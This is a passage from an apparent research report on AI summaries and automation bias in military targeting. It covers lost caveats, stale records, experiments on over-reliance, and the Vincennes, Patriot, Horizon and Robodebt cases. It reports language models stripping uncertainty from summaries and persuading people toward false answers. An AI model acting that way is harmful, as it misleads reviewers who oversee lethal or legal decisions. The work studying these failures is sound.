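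So "not valid after March 2016" may be much more effective than "surveyed March 2011" at keeping a model from relying on an old survey. Usually nobody has recorded the day on which a building's use changed. But commands already limit how old the intelligence behind a target may be, and ordinary software could turn that limit into an expiry date. If the limit were five years, the software would mark Building 7's survey as not valid for supporting an attack after March 2016. The expiry date would show that the survey was too old to use, but not that the building had become a school.

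All of these methods depend on accurate dates. Ahmed and colleagues reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points by ranking newer documents higher, but wrong dates could cause outdated documents to be ranked higher instead. A program that relies on the date of the last review would also treat an outdated description as current if the reviewer had updated the date without looking at the site.

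Another possible safeguard is to have a model explain why two documents disagree, since an outdated source calls for a different response from a false one. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, 2026) tested 11 small, fast models that choose among fixed options on this task. They chose the right reason in 50 to 67 percent of cases, and the documents' dates had no measurable effect on their choices.

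### Summaries of summaries

An answer about a site may go into a target brief, and the brief may become one line on a commander's slide. If each writer, human or machine, works only from the previous text, later writers cannot restore a doubt that an earlier one left out. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a chain in which one model interviewed a person, another extracted the main points and a third answered questions about them. Details were lost at each handover. The stored notes also did not adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the answers presented all of them with equal confidence.

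A check at the end of such a chain removes few false claims. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through a series of models that each saw only the text from the one before. Without any check, 60.7 percent of the false claims survived to the end. Checking the final text reduced that only to 58.4 percent, because the information needed to expose the false claims was already gone. The experiment used financial figures, so the percentages may not carry over to intelligence. Reviewers of target briefs would therefore do better to compare the brief with the original record than with the last summary. This matters especially when someone has already put the text into the official format of an intelligence report, as the analyst did in the ship case.

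### Why the result sounds certain

An experiment by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggests that a long summary can sound more certain than a short, blunt one. They showed 301 people a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For some participants, they varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed.

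Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by how often readers rated a right answer higher than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50 percent. Readers of long explanations scored 54 percent, and those who saw only a line such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" scored 57 percent, which is not a meaningful difference.

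Phrases of doubt strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". The participants were members of the public judging subjects they mostly knew little about, but an officer who has never seen the site is in a similar position.

The nine-word summary of Building 7 therefore probably sounds certain because it omits "possible" and "doubtful", not because it is short. A longer summary could be worse if it accurately described the compound's piers, fuel tanks and guard posts but still left out the 2019 note. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) similarly found that longer summaries scored better on completeness and helpfulness but were not necessarily more accurate. Confusion about dates was one of the three main types of error.

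Expressing doubt in the right places also helps readers. Steyvers and colleagues selected the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy, with "not sure" where the estimate was low and "sure" where it was high. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A tool summarizing a target record would need to match its wording to the doubts in the file, which is a different task, but the result suggests that readers would use those expressions of doubt.

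### Do people do any better?

Defenders of these tools can reply that human briefers drop caveats too. The Belgrade file had lost any indication of how roughly an officer had located the building, and no language model was involved. Agencies also have written rules about caveats, which they would need less if analysts always included them unprompted. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) describes Directive 203, which requires analysts to express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments, and Directive 206, which covers how they describe the quality and credibility of their sources. There seems to be no public measurement of how often analysts fail to do these things.

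Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI and expert summaries of 100 medical articles. The experts' summaries, published in a journal for doctors, did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. This is the best evidence that models can be worse than people at the same job, but the people were specialists writing for other specialists. A tired staff officer might do less well. The comparison also left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts had stayed close to the originals.

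*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) tested quality more broadly and found a smaller gap. Ten specialists compared summaries by experts with summaries by three models. They rated the human ones slightly higher overall, though not on every measure, and correctly identified them in 32 of 50 cases. A model can therefore write a summary that experts find nearly as good as a colleague's, but their ratings don't establish whether it kept every caveat. Summaries left out caveats before AI, and how much worse the problem is with a given model has to be measured for that model.

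### What a better tool could show

A tool also has an advantage over a human briefer because its designers can make it show dates and sources every time. The most reliable way is to have ordinary software, rather than the language model, copy the survey date, the number of sources and the word "possible" from the record and print them next to the summary. This works only for information that has its own field in the database, so the model could still omit an objection that appears only in a paragraph of text.

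Instructions to the model help less reliably. When Du and colleagues told their three models to preserve uncertain statements, the share of conditions that kept their original certainty rose from 43–46 percent to 56–63 percent, but the summaries still stated about a quarter of the conditions as plain fact. Peters and Chin-Yee tested a vaguer request, asking models not to introduce inaccuracies. The number of DeepSeek's 100 medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46 to 87, while for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 31 to 24, so an agency would have to test its own instructions on its own model.

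For conflicting documents, a separate check works better than advice. Liu and colleagues used a program to list the claims that some documents supported and others contradicted, then gave the model the list and asked it to answer again. On questions about common misconceptions where the documents conflicted in this way, the four models tested corrected 37 to 74 percent of their wrong answers and changed fewer than 4 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. Such a check might well have brought back the 2019 note about Building 7, but it could not have found the 2021 remark, because nobody had connected the system that held it.

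Links to sources help only if people open them. In an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 58 percent of the 197 participants who saw citations checked none of them. Those who checked more tended to trust the answers less. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the mere presence of sources made people more confident. Those who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, but some still relied on it too much. A list of sources under a summary could therefore make a stale record more persuasive, particularly if all the links lead to copies of one entry.

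*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a literature review of AI for investigations that use public information, found no paper that demonstrated a language-model system fully meeting the standard for verified intelligence. Under that standard, every claim has a traceable source, confidence levels are accurate, disagreements are visible and an analyst has checked the result. Much military work is secret, so better systems may exist.

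No public evidence shows that an AI summary hid the age of the Minab record, and nobody has reported that any reviewer read a language model's summary of it. CNN's sources say that commanders approved the strike despite warnings about old intelligence. If so, the systems around them still contained information about its age. Someone further down the chain may have read a summary that omitted a date or a doubt, but that is speculation. The analyst's 2019 note about the school is not evidence of a bad summary either, since even a perfect summary of the official targeting database would have left it out.

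## How often reviewers catch a tool's mistakes: the experiments

There are no public figures on how often targeting staff notice a wrong record or summary, so the closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give people a tool, plant mistakes in its output and count how many people notice. Most participants have been students, doctors, pilots or members of the public. The results are still relevant to the dispute because some show whether people check less when a tool seems to be checking for them.

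### Two forms of automation bias, and its opposite

Automation bias takes two forms. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool gave no warning, and a commission error is acting on the tool's wrong advice. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a tool's good advice.

A reviewer can make an omission error when the tool fails to flag a stale record. Suppose a targeting program flags old records but misses the entry for a former barracks, because someone updated its date without checking the site. The reviewer assumes the record is sound because there is no warning, and only glances at a satellite image that shows a playground. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag dated intelligence, so they may have made this kind of mistake at Minab. If a reviewer has no image or other evidence to consult, the failure is not automation bias, because closer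 attention would have revealed nothing.

The same record can also cause a commission error if the program recommends attacking the site and an officer approves the attack despite the playground. The officer may never have opened the image, may have looked at it without noticing the playground, or may have seen the playground and discounted it. A log showing that someone opened the image would therefore not prove that they checked it.

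### Problems the tool does not flag

The classic experiment on omission errors, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people using a flight simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid. The volunteers without the aid performed better, and those with it had a much lower response rate.

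*Automation*, a NASA report from the same line of research, compared people with and without an aid on the same events. It attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid, not to general carelessness. But people with the aid did modestly better on the events the aid handled correctly. A tool can therefore help in most cases and still make people worse at finding the problems it misses.

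Whether such a tool helps depends on how many stale records it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers working alone find 60 of every 100 stale records. With a tool, they act on every warning but check the other records less carefully, finding only 20 percent of the stale ones among them. If the tool flags 70 of the 100, the total is 70 + 6 = 76, which is better than working alone. If it flags 30, the total is 30 + 14 = 44, which is worse. In this example, the tool has to flag more than half of the stale records to improve on reviewers working alone. The worst case is when staff believe the tool is checking for old intelligence but nobody has switched that function on. The tool then flags no stale records, and reviewers find 20 instead of 60.

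Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation did not indicate (an omission error) and to follow a wrong instruction (a commission error). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which suggests that a course for targeting officers might not have saved the school. It may be easier to teach people to question a recommendation than to question the absence of a warning, because a recommendation gives them something to examine.

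Professional pilots make omission errors too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots of airline-style "glass cockpits" feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing indications that had not been there. Investigators of a wrong strike should therefore treat even honest reviewers' memories of what was on the screen with caution.

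All of these experiments used simple automation from the 1990s, so omission errors do not depend on modern AI. The more recent experiments described below test the effect of wrong advice, so omission errors, the type that most resembles what happened at Minab, have the least current evidence.

### Wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

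| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, rather than with no suggestions. It shows that the advice strongly influenced the radiologists, but it overstates the harm of wrong suggestions relative to having no tool, because the right suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column.

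In a newer trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who received the unaltered advice.

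The average understates the effect of the planted errors, because it includes three cases without any. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the group with unaltered advice and in 76.1 percent in the group whose advice included errors. If the errors didn't affect the second group's accuracy in the three cases without them, its doctors were right in about 62 percent of the flawed cases, so they caught many of the errors but far from all. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better on their own.

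Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include such a group. They gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and in most rounds a chatbot was available. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions and the tempting one on others. In the first of their three experiments, with 359 people, participants consulted the chatbot about half the time. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt a machine's answer with little scrutiny.

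People without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. With it, they answered 71 percent correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. If the chatbot is right in a share *p* of cases, average accuracy with it is 71*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*), which exceeds 45.8 once *p* is above about 36 percent. So even people who rarely question a chatbot can gain on average from one that is right more often than that. But if the tool is wrong about a particular stale record, the average is of little use, because only the lower figure applies.

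Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers without being told which ones were wrong, and access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 percent. The experiments therefore do not establish Defense One's claim that people relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

AI advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined only 3 percent. In another, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 28 to 10 percent and raised average confidence from 30 to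 76 out of 100. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared unrequested.

If the analysts who vet targets behave like these participants, a fluent summary on the screen could lead some of them to vote in favour when they would otherwise have abstained. But analysts have more reason to abstain than people taking a film quiz, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether a wrong answer from a person would have had the same effect.

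### Aircraft, the public and West Point cadets

Only two of these experiments used a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 percent of the time.

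Participants with some knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers after its advice, doing so in 25 percent of cases. The figure was about 20 percent among those who knew least about AI and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners. These figures don't measure how often people caught the AI's mistakes, because they count every changed answer, and people were often right to change.

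Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the picture was clear enough to check and the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets changed to the wrong answer in an estimated 8 percent of cases and the public in 18 percent. The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are lower because they also count rounds with correct advice.

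This is the best public evidence that future officers may resist wrong advice better than civilians. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft, while the public identified 52 percent, barely more than guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but that cannot remove every difference between the two groups. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training made the difference.

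The design probably made wrong advice easier for both groups to resist, because everyone had to decide before seeing it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. An officer who opens a list of recommended targets, however, sees the software's answer before deciding.

### Good advice that people ignore

Too little trust in a tool can also do harm. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, and half could use a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who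 had the model evidently missed most of the help it could have given, either because they rejected its advice or because they did not ask the right questions.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That comparison is doubtful because the percentage appears to cover all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. Taken literally, the figure would mean that participants rejected around nine-tenths of the correct advice. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to change it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how common algorithm aversion is.

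Ignored advice matters for targeting because a tool that detects stale records saves lives only if people act on its warnings. If the tool flags 80 percent of stale records and officers act on half of the warnings, they catch 40 percent of the stale records. *Trusting the Tool* notes that frequent false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid, and a tool that flagged every ten-year-old entry would produce many false alarms. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings before the Minab strike resemble ignored advice more than automation bias, although the reported motive was haste, not distrust of the software. The same strike could involve both failures if different people made them.

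### What makes people check more

Experience helps doctors resist wrong advice, at least in medicine studies. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the beginners, though they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise finds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. Beginners also gain more from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The benefit of experience may not extend to other fields, since experience seems to have made the pilots more likely to miss problems the automation did not report.

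The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites some experiments in which people relied on automation more when short of time and others in which they relied on it less. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72 and 75 percent), but the share who rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one fell from about 18 to 6 percent. The similar rate of following wrong answers is somewhat reassuring, because a targeting reviewer may only need to reject a wrong entry, not find out what the building is. But checking a doubtful record may require a new satellite image, which nobody can get in 30 seconds, whereas the puzzles contained everything needed to solve them.

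*Trusting the Tool* reports that a tool's explanations sometimes increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it mainly when checking the output is easier than doing the whole task oneself. This suggests that a dated photograph beside the claim that a site is a barracks would help reviewers more than a paragraph on why it probably is one, because they can check the claim against the photograph in seconds.

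The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. In 2016, some US analysts had to submit a change request to correct a target record, and this extra work may have discouraged corrections.

People respond to what they hear about a tool's reliability. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told testing was still under way. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but an inflated one will lead people to follow wrong advice.

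A signal for each answer may be more useful than a tool's general reputation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method works when the other models are right where the first one was wrong. It would do little about an outdated record, because all three models would read the same entry and the light might well be green.

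Combining feedback with money had one of the largest effects. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been correct. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20 percent in the control group. The design does not separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues, who rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones without that kind of feedback, found smaller gains. With money at stake and no AI, people declined to answer 41 percent of the questions, but with AI available they declined only 8 percent.

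### Would people have believed a colleague?

People deferred to experts and superiors long before there were computers. If they follow wrong advice from a person as often as wrong advice from a tool, their deference to the tool is not a new weakness.

Labelling advice as AI seems to make little difference on its own, and these experiments don't suggest that people are especially deferential to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The clinicians were equally accurate in both cases. The label had no significant effect among the cadets either. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, people were most willing to follow a thoroughly tested human analyst, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still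 in training.

In these labelling experiments the adviser gave a fixed opinion, but a language model can also argue for its advice in conversation, and this changes the results. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared the two kinds of advice. In one experiment, 420 students first answered questions on science, logic and probability. An AI assistant then gave advice on five of them, either in a conversation or in a one-line hint that stated an answer without reasons. In the first four rounds the assistant was either right every time or wrong every time. In the fifth it contradicted a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. The table shows how many students gave up that correct answer.

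| Earlier advice | Feedback after each round? | After a conversation | After a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Overall, conversation persuaded 42 percent of the students, and the hint persuaded 17 percent. The hint resembles the output of a simple rule-based program, which gives a result but no argument for it. Without feedback, students trusted an assistant that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times. Targeting staff may be in a similar position, because they seldom learn that a record was wrong unless a strike based on it becomes a scandal. With feedback, a history of correct answers made the assistant more persuasive, and therefore more dangerous on the one occasion when it was wrong.

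Jones and colleagues then compared GPT-5 with human advisers, whom they told to argue for whichever answer they were assigned. Across all rounds, participants agreed with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the human advisers 65 percent. The gap was wider for false answers. In the final round, the AI persuaded participants in 63 percent of its attempts to argue for a false answer, and the human advisers did so in 33 percent. The researchers had not told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94 percent of those with the AI guessed correctly.

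This is the strongest evidence here that a language model can cause more misplaced trust than a person would. But the human advisers were members of the public with no special knowledge, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. About half the time, they were defending an answer they had rejected. A respected colonel who believes what he is saying might be far more persuasive. The experiment shows that a model is more persuasive than an amateur, which matters most where the model replaces a junior analyst or a database that makes no arguments.

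These comparisons suggest that people defer to a program that draws a box on an image or puts a site on a list much as they defer to other people. A language model that explains its answer can make them more likely to defer than a bare result would. This is still a difference of degree, since a confident colleague can also talk someone out of a correct judgement.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

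None of these experiments tested working targeting staff on classified data, and nobody would have died because of a wrong answer. The cadets came closest, but they were volunteers who received a tiny amount of course credit for a task that took a median of 12 minutes. They also spent only a few seconds on each aircraft, while planned targeting normally allows days. That pace is closer to the 20-second checks reported for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think such reports are probably wrong.

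Professionals doing their usual work may catch more of a tool's mistakes than the experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine had used online workers, who had little reason to care about the outcome, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks. Where experts did work that matched their jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan are counterexamples, since they showed the bias while reading mammograms and diagnosing patients, which are part of their normal work, but even they knew that no patient depended on their answers.

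Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes in practice than in experiments. Researchers plant errors in a third or half of the cases so that they have enough to measure how often reviewers catch them. In a working system errors may be rare, and people stop looking for what they seldom find. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If this holds for targeting, improving a tool from 90 to 99 percent accuracy would reduce the number of mistakes it makes but also the share that reviewers catch. If that share fell from 80 to 40 percent, the number of mistakes that pass review in every 1,000 cases would still fall from 20 to 6. But if the command used the tool's reputation to justify processing four times as many cases, 24 mistakes would pass,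 more than before the improvement.

Because of these differences, no laboratory figure can be used as the catch rate (*c* or *d*) in the formula for wrong strikes. A military could measure its own rate by planting false entries in a training exercise, having some teams review them with the tool and others without it, and comparing the results. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 percent, it would need about 200 planted errors in each group, and more if each team reviewed many of them. Some of the entries should be stale records that the tool does not flag, since recent experiments have neglected those. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was even monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them, and a former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy the tools might be the reason.

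## When institutions took system output as proof: weapons, courts, benefits and police

Experiments can measure how one person responds to a tool's mistake. Once a tool is in use, an institution also decides how much weight to give its output as evidence and who has to disprove it. Armed forces, the British Post Office, an Australian welfare department and American police forces have all made these decisions badly, and official inquiries have examined most of the results. Only the police cases involve AI in the modern sense.

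### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and firing missiles at them. Crootof, like other commentators, treats the case as an example of automation bias. She writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter jet, and that the crew fired despite hard data to the contrary.

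The military's own inquiry found nearly the opposite. Its leader, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's computers. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how far the two differed.

| | In the ship's computers | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
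| Altitude | Climbing steadily, at about 12,400 feet just before the captain turned the firing key | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only a code of the type that civilian aircraft use, though military ones can send it too | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, because Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

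A person, not Aegis, chose the F-14 label. An operator pointed an identification-signal reader at the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft share. The device did not follow moving planes automatically, and the operator left it reading signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and another operator added that tag to the large screens. Crootof cites size as data that contradicted the label, because a fighter is half the size of an airliner, but the ship's radar operators could not judge the size of a contact.

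The large screens could not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller displays on their consoles. One operator kept calling out that the plane was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had unconsciously changed the data to fit the attack he expected. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

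Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer system alone. The captain was in a gun battle with Iranian boats and had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing of the threat. After reviewing the findings, the head of Central Command thought the mistaken report of a descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who also reviewed them, thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, given the other uncertainties and how little time was left. He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the ship would still have classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

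The inquiry cleared both the Navy's officers and its expensive new system, and staff from the Aegis programme helped to analyse the tapes. Both facts are reasons for caution, but the crew of another ship, USS Sides, observed the same climb and the same type of code. A more serious problem is that the tapes did not record what the captain and his adviser had called up on their consoles.

Aegis may also have introduced an error of its own. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the Navy's history director, writes that the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet, which was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred. But his timeline records that an operator on the Vincennes called up the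 old number for five seconds shortly before the launch, when the aircraft then assigned that number was flying at 448 knots. The crew's figure was 445, close enough that Cox may well be right.

People outside the Vincennes did defer to Aegis. The admiral who approved the engagement had no usable data link to check the report, and he agreed partly because he trusted the system. According to Cox, the captain of the Sides judged the plane to be an airliner but did not pass this on, because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. The 1988 findings record only that he judged the plane no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight and telling an officer, who did not remember being told.

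The Vincennes is therefore a better example of people treating a person's guess as fact once someone has typed it into a system than of a crew obeying a machine. The head of Central Command wrote that entering the aircraft as an F-14 created a "positive, authoritative identification", although that identification rested on one signal that never reappeared.

### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had used radar data to misclassify one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained the crews to trust the software.

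An aircraft given such a label can still identify itself as friendly by answering an electronic challenge. But this identification system performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire, but MIT Technology Review reports that the batteries had little or no contact with these planes. The crews were also poorly prepared to notice the mistake themselves. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an army briefing which said that the crews had trained mainly against missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

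Patriot's record can look very good or very bad, depending on whether its errors are compared with friendly flights or with its own engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 flights. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against their own side. The US Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. Enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights that even a tiny rate of false alarms produced a large share of the shots.

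The Defense Science Board thought the automatic setting would have suited a heavy missile attack, and it judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It recommended giving operators more control and warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes, so nobody can say how many of the errors a more sceptical crew would have caught.

### Horizon and the courts

Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, where subpostmasters run most local branches. Staff entered each branch's transactions, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should hold. Bugs sometimes made it show gains and losses that did not exist. The Post Office treated the false shortfalls as real debts and as evidence of crime.

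About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves as a result, and at least 59 contemplated suicide. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

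English law made it harder to challenge the figures. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains that Parliament then repealed this requirement. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Expert Witness Institute describes how the presumption works, and in a Horizon prosecution it had this effect:

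1. The Post Office produced Horizon's figures.
2. The court presumed that they were correct.
3. The subpostmaster had to show that Horizon might not have been working properly.
4. Only then did the Post Office have to prove that it was.

Few subpostmasters could get past the third step, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of bugs. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that employees of both knew the later version, Horizon Online, could show false gains and losses, though Williams left the detailed evidence for a later volume. Senior Post Office staff also knew that the original version could make errors, according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

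This goes beyond the laboratory findings on deference, in which people followed a machine because they did not know it was wrong. In the inquiry's words, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office later spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. Training staff to be more sceptical helps little when managers have reasons to defend the output.

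The justice ministry has pointed out that without the presumption, cases could take longer because prosecutors would have to prove that every device worked. A compromise would be to require a system's owner to disclose its known faults before relying on it. The UK government asked for views on the rule in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. The presumption was still in force later that year, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

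### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two seemed inconsistent, it issued a debt notice without human oversight, as The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* explains.

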